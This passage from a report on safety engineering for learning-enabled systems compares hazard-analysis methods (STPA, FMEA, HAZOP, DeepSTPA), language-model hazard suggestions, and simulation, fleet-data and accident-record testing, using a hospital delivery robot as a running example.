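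The method takes a lot of work. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* mentions one analysis with more than 1,000 distinct causal factors that could lead to unsafe control actions. Molloy and McDermid find the method limited when a person and a machine share control of a car, although they think analysts can extend it. They prefer HAZOP for sensing, where the question is how information gets distorted on its way through the system.

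### A learned controller and its monitor

Developers often protect a learned component with a run-time monitor, a simpler program that checks the component's outputs and overrides the unsafe ones. The monitor is another controller in the diagram, with unsafe control actions of its own. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues applied STPA to such a system before anyone had built it.

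They considered a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft. A monitor checks that each of the network's commands keeps the aircraft at least a minimum distance from the lead aircraft and inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around the test area. If a command would break either limit, the monitor substitutes the closest safe command. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time, and a second monitor hands control to that pilot if values such as speed or roll leave a set range.

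The analysis found several gaps in the many layers that guard against harm from the network. For example, the crew may have to enter a new geofence during the flight, when the aircraft could already be too close to the new boundary for any command to keep it inside. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require a check that the aircraft is far enough from both the fence and the lead aircraft, and they want the pilot to get the result before the new fence reaches the monitor.

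The monitor also leaves people to enforce the "soft" limits, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's jet wash or keeping that aircraft in sight. A pilot who believed that the monitor enforced these limits might not intervene, so one requirement is to tell the pilot that it does not. The analysis showed that the design needed six more signals, including the network's status and faults and whose commands the aircraft is currently following.

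The network and the monitor receive the same position reports, so a wrong position for the lead aircraft could cause the network to issue a dangerous command and the monitor to approve it. Hobbs and colleagues require each aircraft to check whether the reported values are plausible. The hospital team would face the same problem if it added a monitor that used the output of the existing person detector.

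These findings are useful, and engineers got them early enough to change the design cheaply. They do not show how many hazards the analysis missed, since Hobbs and colleagues did not compare it with an actual flight or another method.

### Including the developers in the diagram

The cause of a hazard in a learned component is often a decision about data or training made months earlier. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two included the system's development. The others covered only operation, and none looked inside the learned model.

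Their own version, DeepSTPA, extends the control diagram in both directions. It treats developers as controllers, whose commands include choosing the data, setting up the training and approving the model. It also divides the model into its layers, the successive stages of calculation in a neural network. Some of the same researchers had earlier extended the guide-word approach in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Conmy and colleagues.

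Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and reward in a simulator. Ordinary STPA shows that the learned component may fail to give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA adds possible reasons for this failure. A developer may have left a secondary goal out of the reward, so the system never learned to pursue it, or may have chosen the wrong training settings. A layer inside the model may also process the image in steps too coarse to keep the detail the system needs.

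Qi and colleagues rated STPA and DeepSTPA on six attributes. They judged that STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but that DeepSTPA takes more time and effort. These ratings come from DeepSTPA's developers, who did not support them with a count of hazards or a second team of analysts. Some of the results are also less specific than they look. An overly coarse layer is more a cause of errors than a command, and several of the proposed requirements, such as adding variety to the training data, are standard practice in machine learning.

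The idea of treating developers as controllers is more convincing than the example. In the hospital, the person who gives the command "approve the detector for use" sees only the overall recall of 99%. The diagram would show that this person gets no feedback about smaller groups, such as people on crutches.

### Where to draw the boundary

Both HAZOP and STPA examine only what the analysts include in their model of the system. If the hospital team draws the boundary around only the robot, the assistant's command is an outside input that is either right or wrong. If the boundary also includes the assistant, the team can ask why the command might be wrong. If it includes the hospital's management as well, the team can ask who decided that one assistant should look after six robots and answer the switchboard at night.

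Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, looked at how widely researchers draw this boundary. They reviewed 22 projects from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, in fields from health care to quarrying. Several projects had consulted users or applied STPA, but only one, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, had used a method for studying the whole setting in which people would use the system. Its researchers observed and interviewed staff, and considered the people, their tasks and tools, the organisation, and the physical and external environment.

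Preston and colleagues reviewed a project on fruit-picking robots in which the team had listed hazards and rated their severity. The reviewers could not tell whether the team had considered the full system, and concluded that it could have missed some hazards, but they did not name any. Their review relies on hindsight and on the projects' own reports, so it shows how rarely researchers study the wider setting but not how much they overlook as a result.

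Analyses that draw the system boundary narrowly are likely to overlook hazards. Preston and colleagues describe how people who used to steer ships may instead supervise several remotely, understand each situation less well, receive too much information at once and gradually lose their skills. The Tempe accident is a stronger argument, because an analysis that covered only the car, or even the car and its driver, would have left out Uber's weak supervision of its operators.

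A new machine can also change what people around it do. Preston and colleagues suggest that autonomous equipment in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside. In the hospital corridor, the robot replaces porters who used to walk past at all hours and would have noticed a patient on the floor. If the team rated a collision with a fallen patient "improbable" because somebody always finds such patients quickly, using the robot could make that assumption false, particularly at night. The team would not discover this by analysing the robot's camera, software or commands, and the porters are the people most likely to point it out.

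Every extension of the boundary makes the analysis longer, and there is no natural place to stop. Under UL's criterion, the safety case covers an "item" that includes any infrastructure, services and support processes that materially affect the vehicle's safety, even if they would not normally count as part of the vehicle. By that criterion, the hospital team's analysis should include the assistant's workload and, once somebody has noticed that the hazard log relies on them, the porters' rounds. But UL excludes the risks that people add or remove by driving or supervising the vehicle, so a team that followed only the standard could leave out much of what happens at a supervisor's desk.

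## Do structured methods, wider teams and language models find more hazards?

The hospital team does not have time to apply every method, invite everyone who uses the corridors and follow up every suggestion from a language model, so it needs to know which of these finds the most hazards that matter. Researchers have made only a few direct comparisons, mostly on systems without learned components, and nobody can check the results against a complete list of hazards.

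### STPA against older methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. For each task, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to list software safety requirements.

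| Mean result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The STPA groups reported significantly more requirements than the others. They also took longer, though not by enough to explain the difference.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of all true items found, but they use it for the share of all the requirements that the three methods produced together. The three means add up to 100%, which would happen only if no requirement appeared on two lists, or if repeated requirements counted each time. The second seems more likely. In that case the measure compares the lengths of the lists, and hazards that every group missed would not affect it. The results for each method also come from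 only three lists, written by students who rated their own experience of safety analysis as low.

A comparison by two researchers gave a more even result. For Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, one researcher had applied STPA to a car's collision avoidance system, and another then applied FMEA without reviewing the first one's results. The STPA list had 22 hazards and the FMEA list 21. Eleven of the STPA entries matched 13 of the FMEA entries, which left 11 hazards that only STPA had brought out and eight that only FMEA had. (Their diagram shows nine for STPA, apparently because it subtracts the 13 matching FMEA entries from the STPA total.)

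Each method found some important hazards that the other missed. Only the STPA list included unnecessary braking, like SMIRK's "ghost braking". Only the FMEA list included a failure to activate the manual brake, which tied for the highest risk score in that analysis. Neither list included a human error, although the system depends on how the driver responds to a warning. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods gave similar results, though STPA gave more detailed causes. But each method had only one analyst, so the differences could come from the analysts as easily as from the methods.

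Other comparisons support STPA more strongly. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, for example, favours it over functional hazard analysis for systems with a lot of interacting software. Sulaman and colleagues point out that many earlier comparisons came from people who had helped develop STPA. In one of these, Fleming and colleagues derived 19 safety requirements for a new air traffic procedure that were missing from the official analyses. These requirements were useful for the procedure, but a second analysis with any method might have added some.

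For general-purpose AI, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that companies without a structured method first try STPA on a narrow problem. They would weigh the number of new loss scenarios it produced, and the severity of the losses, against the cost. This is a better measure than the length of a hazard list, but it is still a proposal and there are no results yet.

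### Why a longer list may not be a better one

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) most clearly shows the problem of having no complete list of hazards to check results against. It studied a community service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks with the same facilitators. One team spent two hours on a structured brainstorm of "what if" questions and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a health care version of FMEA and listed 72.

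Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. The lists also overlapped little with the risks already known from incident investigations, staff interviews and the service's governance board. Potts and colleagues explain that they could not say which list was closer to the truth, because nobody can know all the risks. The low overlap suggests that each team missed many risks, and a later section covers whether a safety case can use such overlaps to estimate how many.

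Even deciding whether two entries describe the same risk takes judgement. Two researchers matched the lists independently and reached only moderate agreement, so they added a category for partial matches. One entry on the first list, that the patient is unaware of an invitation, corresponded to two on the FMEA list, one for each way an invitation could go astray. A team that splits its entries therefore scores higher. Sometimes the higher score is deserved, because specific entries are more useful, but padding raises the count too. Counting also gives minor harms, such as a late lunch, the same weight as serious ones, such as a broken hip. Of the 72 risks on the FMEA list, the team marked 42 for further analysis and gave only 12 of those the highest rating.

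The choice of people may matter as much as the choice of method. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process of care and found few of the same risks. Differences between people also make it hard to generalise from studies with students. An experienced engineer remembers many hazards from past projects, so a method's prompts might add less to the engineer's list than to a student's, but the engineer might also get more out of each prompt.

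### What machine-learning practitioners made of FMEA and STPA

Counts are also weak evidence of whether AI developers could use these methods. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination. None had expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer took about five minutes to introduce each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then spent about ten minutes talking through how they would apply it to a system they had assessed before.

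Many participants liked FMEA's ordered steps, which would give structure to the exercises they already used to imagine harms. They could easily name failures, such as a chatbot responding unfavourably to postcodes from poorer areas, but doubted they could name them all. They got stuck when they tried to divide a model into functions, because a large neural network has no separate part for each thing it does. They also noticed that FMEA does not prompt analysts to consider how people and the system interact.

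STPA helped with those interactions, and participants liked that it starts from the people affected and what they could lose. They found it harder to draw the control diagram. Some did not know where to put the boundary when, for example, the harm was ecological, and one researcher said it was very difficult to get machine-learning teams to write down a model of their whole system. An ethicist warned that commands and feedback represent social relations poorly. Participants also questioned how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

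They expected their employers to be a bigger obstacle than the methods. Companies reward product teams for launching features, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. One product manager thought that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

Rismani and colleagues present these as first impressions. No participant completed an analysis, and the interviews left too little time for useful feedback on loss scenarios, the last step of STPA. The study is a good guide to what training would have to cover, but it cannot show whether either method would have helped the participants find more hazards.

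### Who is in the room

Several participants also worried about who takes part. An AI ethicist described blind spots in a team that judged global products from an American point of view. A product manager said that the people with the right knowledge are usually outside the team, and that finding them, explaining the project to them and getting their help takes time and money.

Each group of outsiders should contribute something different. In the hospital, porters know how people really use the corridors, and patients know what they would do if a robot stopped in front of them. A physiotherapist could tell the team that unsteady patients lean on whatever is nearest. That might have alerted the team to the hazard of a patient leaning on the stationary cart, which the decision table missed. An independent reviewer has not spent months on the design, so they have less reason to defend it.

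The low overlap in the warfarin study supports asking several kinds of people, since interviews, investigations and workshops each brought up different risks. But the two workshop teams also found different risks, even though Potts and colleagues had matched them by profession. So some of the variety comes from asking anyone new, whatever they know. Measuring what patients or porters add would require comparing teams with and without them, which none of these studies did.

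Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, give a small example of what users can contribute. They analysed a system that automatically draws up radiotherapy plans, and asked two groups of clinical users in South Africa about the ten new failures with the highest risk scores. The users said several were unlikely at their clinics because medical physicists check each plan and oncologists review it again. They were more concerned about someone accidentally exporting the wrong plan, which was similar to a failure the developers' team had ranked only ninth.

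The users mostly corrected likelihood estimates, which is valuable but different from finding unlisted hazards. Nair and colleagues had asked about the likelihood and relevance of failures already on the list. Outsiders would probably add more new hazards if the team asked them to write their own list before showing them the existing one.

### Language models as a source of suggestions

A language model can suggest hazards for much less money than a workshop costs. STPA is an obvious place to use one because it takes so much work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) argues for giving the repetitive parts of STPA to a model. Diemert and Weber had already tried ChatGPT on hazard analysis in 2023, as had Qi and colleagues.

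In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) apply GPT-4o to an example system, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The model first listed 20 groups with an interest in the chatbot, from hikers to local businesses, and then 145 losses they might suffer. It suggested 1,159 hazards for those losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and then merged them into 50 under human supervision. The model also proposed 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard, and the researchers chose and combined some of them into a control diagram. Finally, the model went through the ways a command can be unsafe and suggested reasons why somebody might give such a command.

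Some of the results were useful. The researchers say they would not have anticipated that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions. The later steps also revealed that their own design gave nobody the job of checking the monitoring dashboard.

The example also shows how important entries can be overlooked in a long list. Hong and colleagues chose three of the 50 hazards for further work: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They left out the dangerous trails, the only hazard among their published examples that could kill someone. That entry also combines harm to birds from a trail through a nesting site with harm to hikers from a trail in a thunderstorm, and each needs a different safeguard. The researchers did not count how many suggestions were wrong. They present the example as an illustration,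 and warn that developers without safety training may produce a more superficial analysis with such help.

Newer tools leave fewer choices to the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for each pairing of a command with one of STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. It also checks the text for known faults of such tools, including citations of nonexistent safety standards and requirements too vague to test.

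The slots guarantee that the model considers every command in the control diagram, but the model draws that diagram freely. If it leaves the porters out of the hospital robot's diagram, there will be no slot for anything they do. Tetteh and colleagues measured how the tool behaves and how consistent it is, but not how many real hazards it finds. They also had trouble matching lists by their items' labels, because two models' lists could appear completely different when the models had used different names for the same controllers.

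### How many suggestions were worth having

Nair and colleagues provide the most useful numbers, because two teams of experts had already analysed the radiotherapy system and listed 68 and 290 possible failures. Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the system, each asked a language model of their choice for more. They used four models in total and worded their own requests.

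| Suggestions from the models | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, or too vague or implausible to use | 44 | 23% |
| Duplicates | 67 | 35% |
| New failures | 79 | 42% |
| *of which high-risk* | 3 | 2% |

The team scored each new failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three scores. Three failures scored above 125, the threshold for high risk. In the highest-scoring one, at 360, users skip their own quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. In another, everyone leaves the checking to somebody else, and in the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines the software draws on the scan.

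Finding three serious failures in 190 suggestions is a good result if the failures were new. An earlier team had already listed one of them, the omission of necessary quality checks. Nair and colleagues count theirs separately because it is caused by confusion about roles, whereas the earlier entry concerned people trusting the automated plan too much. They made an equally fine distinction between useful and useless suggestions. They kept "responsibility silently deferred to others" but rejected hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions, even though such hesitation could be one reason an error gets through.

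It is also hard to say how much the models contributed. Experts prompted them repeatedly, and the same experts might have thought of some of these failures if they had spent the time on another workshop. A second group working without a model would have settled this, but the study did not have one.

Models did worse when they had to judge how serious a hazard is. In the radiotherapy study, they gave the new failures an average risk score of 110, against 36 from the experts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested the same skill on a larger scale, with nine models and 1,000 cases from the car industry's hazard analyses. In every case the car produces drive force that nobody requested, but the road, weather and traffic vary. The models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, and rate how common the situation is, how severe the harm would be, and how easily people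 could avoid it. Under ISO 26262, those three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the resulting risk class, on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was travelling at 40 km/h and already slowing down. The engineers judged that people could easily avoid a collision, but the model rated it as hardly avoidable, which raised the risk class by two levels. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models erred in the other direction, assigning 41% of the cases that needed special safety measures to the class that needs none, up from 15%. Since models overrate risk in some settings and underrate it in others, a team cannot correct the ratings by a fixed amount.

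Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating risk. Their results only partly support this. The models identified nearly everyone at risk, but scored no more than 0.2 out of 1 for describing how the malfunction leads to harm in the given scenario. They tended to leave out important details, such as bends and slippery surfaces. Some of the low scores may understate the models' ability. In one published example, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road that is missing from the scenario summary. The test also supplies the malfunction and the hazard, so it cannot show whether a model would have found a hazard nobody had listed. More capable models have come out since both studies and may well have lower error rates.

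### Familiar hazards and idle analysts

A language model learns from existing text, so it may mostly suggest hazards that people have already written about. Nair and colleagues could have measured this in their radiotherapy study. They removed suggestions that the two earlier analyses had already listed, but they do not say how many they removed.

Some evaluations reward tools for repeating known hazards. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores generated scenarios by their similarity to events in a database of voluntary incident reports. It acknowledges that a scenario can be plausible without resembling any past event, and that catastrophic accidents are under-represented in the database. A developer who improved a tool by this score would be training it to leave out hazards unlike those already reported, which are the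 ones a hazard analysis most needs to add.

Indirect evidence comes from another task, listing the limitations of cancer research papers. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* reports that models tended to name similar limitations to one another, while experts named different and complementary ones. Each model also tended to combine points from several experts. If hazard analysis works the same way, one model would add broad knowledge to the hospital team, but a second and third model would add less than a porter and a physiotherapist. The 67 duplicates in the radiotherapy study fit this pattern.

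The other danger is that analysts stop thinking once they have a long, fluent list. Hong and colleagues warn of over-reliance, but none of these studies measured it. The order of work probably matters. In the radiotherapy study, experts had produced their own lists years before anyone asked a model, and the team did not look at the models' risk scores when it discussed its own. The hospital team could likewise write its own list first, then ask a model for additions and record each entry's source in the hazard log. After a year of deliveries, it could check which of the robot's near misses were on the list and who or what had suggested them.

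## How do testing and field data reveal scenarios that nobody listed?

Workshops, guide words and language models all work from descriptions, so they find only hazards that somebody can describe in advance. A team can also run the system in many real or simulated situations and see what goes wrong. This is the main way to look for what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios. The team can combine known conditions systematically, have a program search a simulator for the worst outcome, look through recordings of normal operation, or recreate past accidents as tests.

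### Combining conditions

If the hospital team describes each encounter in the corridor by ten conditions, such as the lighting, the robot's load and the person's posture, with three possible values each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At five minutes per test, running them all would take about 205 days without a break.

*Combinatorial testing* requires only that every pair of values, such as "night" and "full load", occur together in at least one test. Ten conditions form 45 pairs of conditions, and each of those has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, which makes 405 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of them. According to tables by Colbourn et al. (2010), 14 tests can cover all 405, and the team could run them in 70 minutes. Covering groups of three or more values takes more tests.

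| Values that must occur together | Combinations to cover | Tests that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 | 405 | 14 |
| Every 3 | 3,240 | 45 |
| Every 4 | 17,010 | 159 |
| All 10 | 59,049 | 59,049 |

*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) automated the procedure for self-driving cars. The tool takes a list of conditions and a list of combinations that cannot occur, and generates outline scenarios that cover as many of the remaining combinations as possible. It then turns each outline into several concrete tests by choosing a suitable place on the map and setting exact positions and speeds. In these tests, Apollo 6, an open-source driving system, sometimes could not make a simple right turn.

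Studies of past software failures support testing small groups of values together. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most failures, and that progressively fewer involved three or more. In several studies, tests of all groups of four to six values found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. Testing only pairs is not enough. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) examined, about 40% of the failures depended on a single value and another 30% on a pair, so almost a third depended on at least three.

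The example below shows such a failure. Its four tests cover every pair of values for three of the robot's conditions.

| Test | Lighting | Load | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Empty | Walking unaided |
| 2 | Day | Full | On crutches |
| 3 | Night | Empty | On crutches |
| 4 | Night | Full | Walking unaided |

Suppose the detector is slow to report people on crutches at night, and a full load lengthens the robot's braking distance. In test 2, the robot stops in time because it detects the patient early, and in test 3 because it is empty. The robot would hit a patient on crutches only at night with a full load, and none of the four tests combines those three values. With ten conditions, 14 tests can include at most 1,680 of the 3,240 combinations of three values, so the team would leave nearly half of them untried.

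Testing every combination of three listed conditions would catch this hazard, but not one that depends on something missing from the list, such as a drip stand. It might also miss hazards that depend on the order of events or on a distance that falls between two tested values. A detector that only sometimes misses people on crutches may also pass the one test that includes them.

It is unclear how well the evidence from ordinary software carries over to learned components. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that the approach assumes most failures involve few factors. A detector's output depends on thousands of pixels, and dim light, a patterned gown, a low camera angle and a partly hidden leg might each contribute a little to a miss that happens only when all four are present.

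### Searching a simulator for the worst outcome

In *search-based testing*, a program uses the result of each simulated test to choose the next one. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, tried this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, together with its manufacturer, ANYbotics. The procedure is simple:

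1. An engineer builds a starting scene, such as two boxes with a two-metre gap between them.
2. The robot crosses the scene in the simulator, and the program records how close it comes to an obstacle.
3. The program moves, resizes or rotates the obstacles and runs the scene again.
4. It looks for the changes that bring the robot closest to an obstacle, and repeats the process from there.

The search produced 429 tests for an experimental navigation program from five starting scenes. The robot reached its goal safely in only 40.3% of them. In another 42.2%, a separate safety function stopped it just before a collision. The program performed poorly when gaps were narrower than 1.5 metres. It sometimes took too much risk, and sometimes rejected a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route.

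The search selects for difficulty, so these figures do not estimate how often the robot would fail at a real site. They do show that a few simple scenes can lead to many failures. After using the method on its own software for six months, ANYbotics surveyed eight of its engineers. All eight rated the method effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures, and half found its scenes more challenging than their usual hand-made tests. The company keeps the counts confidential, so the comparison with planned tests relies on the engineers' opinions. Only three of the eight had much direct experience with the tool.

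In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program controls the system's surroundings step by step, for example by steering other vehicles, and looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Suppose two simulated sequences both end with the hospital robot hitting somebody. In one, a visitor stops suddenly (one encounter in 20) and then steps backwards (one in 10 of those), a probability of 1 in 200. In the other, a child runs out of the lift (1 in 1,000) and slips (1 in 100 of those), a probability of 1 in 100,000. The search should report the visitor's sequence first. This ranking helps a team that cannot fix everything, but it does not account for how badly each person would be hurt.

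In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues applied the idea to a ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The learning program steers several other ships and is rewarded for creating collision risks and penalized for abrupt changes of course. Suppliers often deliver a ship's software as closed modules that the program cannot fully inspect, so it compensates by using a memory of earlier observations. The trained program remained effective after the researchers swapped in a different version of the collision-avoidance system, so a team could reuse such a program after an update instead of starting again.

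### What the simulator and the score leave out

However, a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so randomly chosen routes will rarely test one. Practitioners interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) said that searches usually ignore sensor quality. A search with perfect simulated sensors could not find the hospital detector's trouble with crutches.

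The obstacles in the ANYmal scenes were plain, stationary boxes, cylinders and walls. Most of the engineers thought the difference from real sites was manageable. During field tests of the released software, engineers found two new types of failure, although one engineer said they had never come across a failure that the search had not already produced. The search evidently did not replace the field tests, but it helped the team diagnose the new failures after engineers asked for simulated tests aimed at them.

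Simulators also produce failures that would not happen in reality. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method for finding more failures with a small number of real tests. The method runs many simulations, compares some of them with real results to learn where the simulator is wrong, and uses the corrected predictions to choose the next real tests. In tasks involving driving, robot arms and a four-legged robot, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. It corrects for errors in how a scenario is simulated, but it does not help with scenarios that nobody can build in the simulator.

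A search is also limited by its score. If the hospital team scores each run by the robot's smallest distance from a person, a robot that stands still and blocks a resuscitation team gets a perfect score. The team could penalize blocking the corridor, but only after identifying that hazard. Searches are therefore better at finding new triggering conditions for a known kind of harm than at finding new kinds of harm. A simulation that stops at the first contact also can't show a car dragging somebody while pulling over, as Cruise's car did. Letting the simulation continue after a collision would help, as would having somebody watch a sample of the runs, including some with good scores.

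The practitioners also had the opposite worry, that a search would produce unrealistic or extremely improbable scenarios. *Dynasto* (2026) argues that a search should look for varied and plausible failures, not just many of them. It uses a learning program to control the other vehicles' behaviour and a second search to choose their starting positions and speeds.

Plausibility rules can exclude real hazards from the search. Sitorus and colleagues penalize abrupt turns, which makes sense for ships because they turn slowly. The same penalty for people in a corridor would steer the search away from a child who darts sideways or a patient who collapses. If a team builds its own sense of what is realistic into the score, it may miss hazards it wrongly considered unrealistic. It seems safer to run the search without the rule first and have people sort through the results, even if many are useless.

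### Looking through recorded operation

Recordings of normal operation contain events that no simulator developer thought of. To search them, a team defines signs of trouble, such as hard braking, a small distance to a person, or a detection that comes and goes. A program extracts every matching moment, and people sort these into groups and work out what each group's cases have in common. The team can then turn each group into a scenario and vary it in simulation.

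NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) shows how searching fleet data can build on a single observation. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in the oncoming lane. Zoox then searched its fleet data for similar events and, by 5 December, had identified 62 unnecessary lane crossings at or near intersections. None led to a collision. The causes included wrongly labelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

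Engineers who examined only the August event might have found one of these causes and considered the problem solved. Zoox's software update of 7 November dealt with only some of the crossings, and the company needed a second update in December. The attempts to avoid blocking traffic resemble the behaviour behind Waymo's first school-bus recall.

A recording without an accident can still be useful. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended without a failure. It restarts the simulation at those moments with small changes, such as a slightly different position. Many of the near misses then became failures. The hospital team could do the same with moments from real deliveries if its simulator can reproduce them.

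The team can also find unusual inputs with a novelty detector, a program that flags images unlike the training data. The National Academies explain that it will miss some because a neural network learns only the features it needs for its task. The detector may therefore not flag a new kind of object that differs only in other features. Engineers can measure the detector's accuracy on novelties they have held back, but they cannot check before deployment whether those represent the novelties it will encounter.

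Another gap in the robot's own records arises when the detector misses a patient. The log then shows an empty corridor, and a search for small distances to people will not return that moment. The team needs signs that do not depend on the detector, such as a bump, a jump in the wheel motors' current, or a complaint from a nurse. Somebody should also check a random sample of the camera footage.

Recordings also contain few rare events. If a patient lies in the robot's path once in 10,000 deliveries, there is about a 61% chance that recordings of 5,000 deliveries contain no example. Recording more deliveries would help, but it would also expose patients to the hazard. For rare and severe events, the team does better to start from past accidents, including those involving other people's machines.

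### Turning accident records into tests

Developers of self-driving systems must report crashes to NHTSA, and each report combines fixed categories, such as the type of road, with a written description. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, turned these reports into simulated tests. They sorted the crashes into 20 groups by category and description, so that rare types would get their own tests. For each group, a language model rewrote a crash description to suit the simulator, converted it into settings such as speeds and starting positions, and adjusted those settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

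Only nine of the 235 crashes that Parashar and Fan used involved roadworks. Twenty crashes picked at random would have included fewer than one of these on average, but the grouping produced three roadworks scenarios. The driving program under test collided with something at the first attempt in four of the 20 scenarios. All four contained roadworks, though the language model had added them to one by mistake, and the program often drove into the cones. Parashar and Fan contrast this with a standard test in which the car ahead brakes. That test would not have revealed the problem, because testers vary the speeds of the two cars but not the surroundings.

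The experiment used a simple car-following program, so its collisions with cones are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. The experiment is better evidence that the grouping is useful, because it revealed a weakness with only 20 tests. Waymo's recalls over ramp closures and closed freeway lanes also suggest that roadworks deserve attention.

Parashar and Fan discarded most of the 2,295 crash reports. They excluded 384 with redacted descriptions and another 1,676 in which the vehicles' movements were unknown or, like reversing, hard to reproduce in the simulator. Crashes during unusual manoeuvres may well be the most instructive, but they are also the most likely to be excluded for this second reason. A team should read the discarded reports too, since it can log a hazard even if it can't simulate it.

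The language model also made up a plausible crash for one group whose records contained no useful details of the real one. The invented crash may still be a good test, but the team should label it as invented, because a safety case that presents it as a real accident would overstate its evidence.

### Indicators after release

Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to work done before deployment, but the top claim in their safety case covers the system's whole operational life. The team therefore has to keep checking after release whether the claims still hold. For this purpose, UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*, which Koopman (2021) describes as monitoring the validity of the claims in the safety case. The hospital robot might have indicators like these.

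| Claim or assumption in the safety case | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The detector reports people early enough for the robot to stop | Share of people whom the detector first reports less than two metres away |
| The robot clears the route within ten seconds of a staff request | Share of requests that take longer |
| The assistant looks at the picture before approving a move | Share of approvals sent within two seconds of the picture's arrival |
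| Staff find fallen patients within minutes | Time from fall to discovery in the nurses' records |

The team sets a limit for each indicator in advance and decides what to do if the robot exceeds it. For instance, if a tenth of approvals arrive within two seconds, the assistant is probably approving moves without looking, and the team can act before anyone gets hurt.

Koopman's 2021 blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* separates leading from lagging metrics. Leading metrics, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect, can warn of a problem before an accident, while lagging metrics, such as the number of collisions, count harm afterwards. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, concludes that regulators need both because traffic safety statistics alone are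 not enough. A single hospital robot might go years without a serious collision even if its detector were getting worse.

However, indicators only track claims that somebody has already written, so they don't cover unlisted hazards. The hospital team should therefore also count the events that match no entry in the hazard log. If such events keep occurring, even at a low rate, that would suggest the list is still far from complete. The next section covers whether a team can use these counts to estimate the number of unseen hazards.

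### After an update, a retrained model or a move

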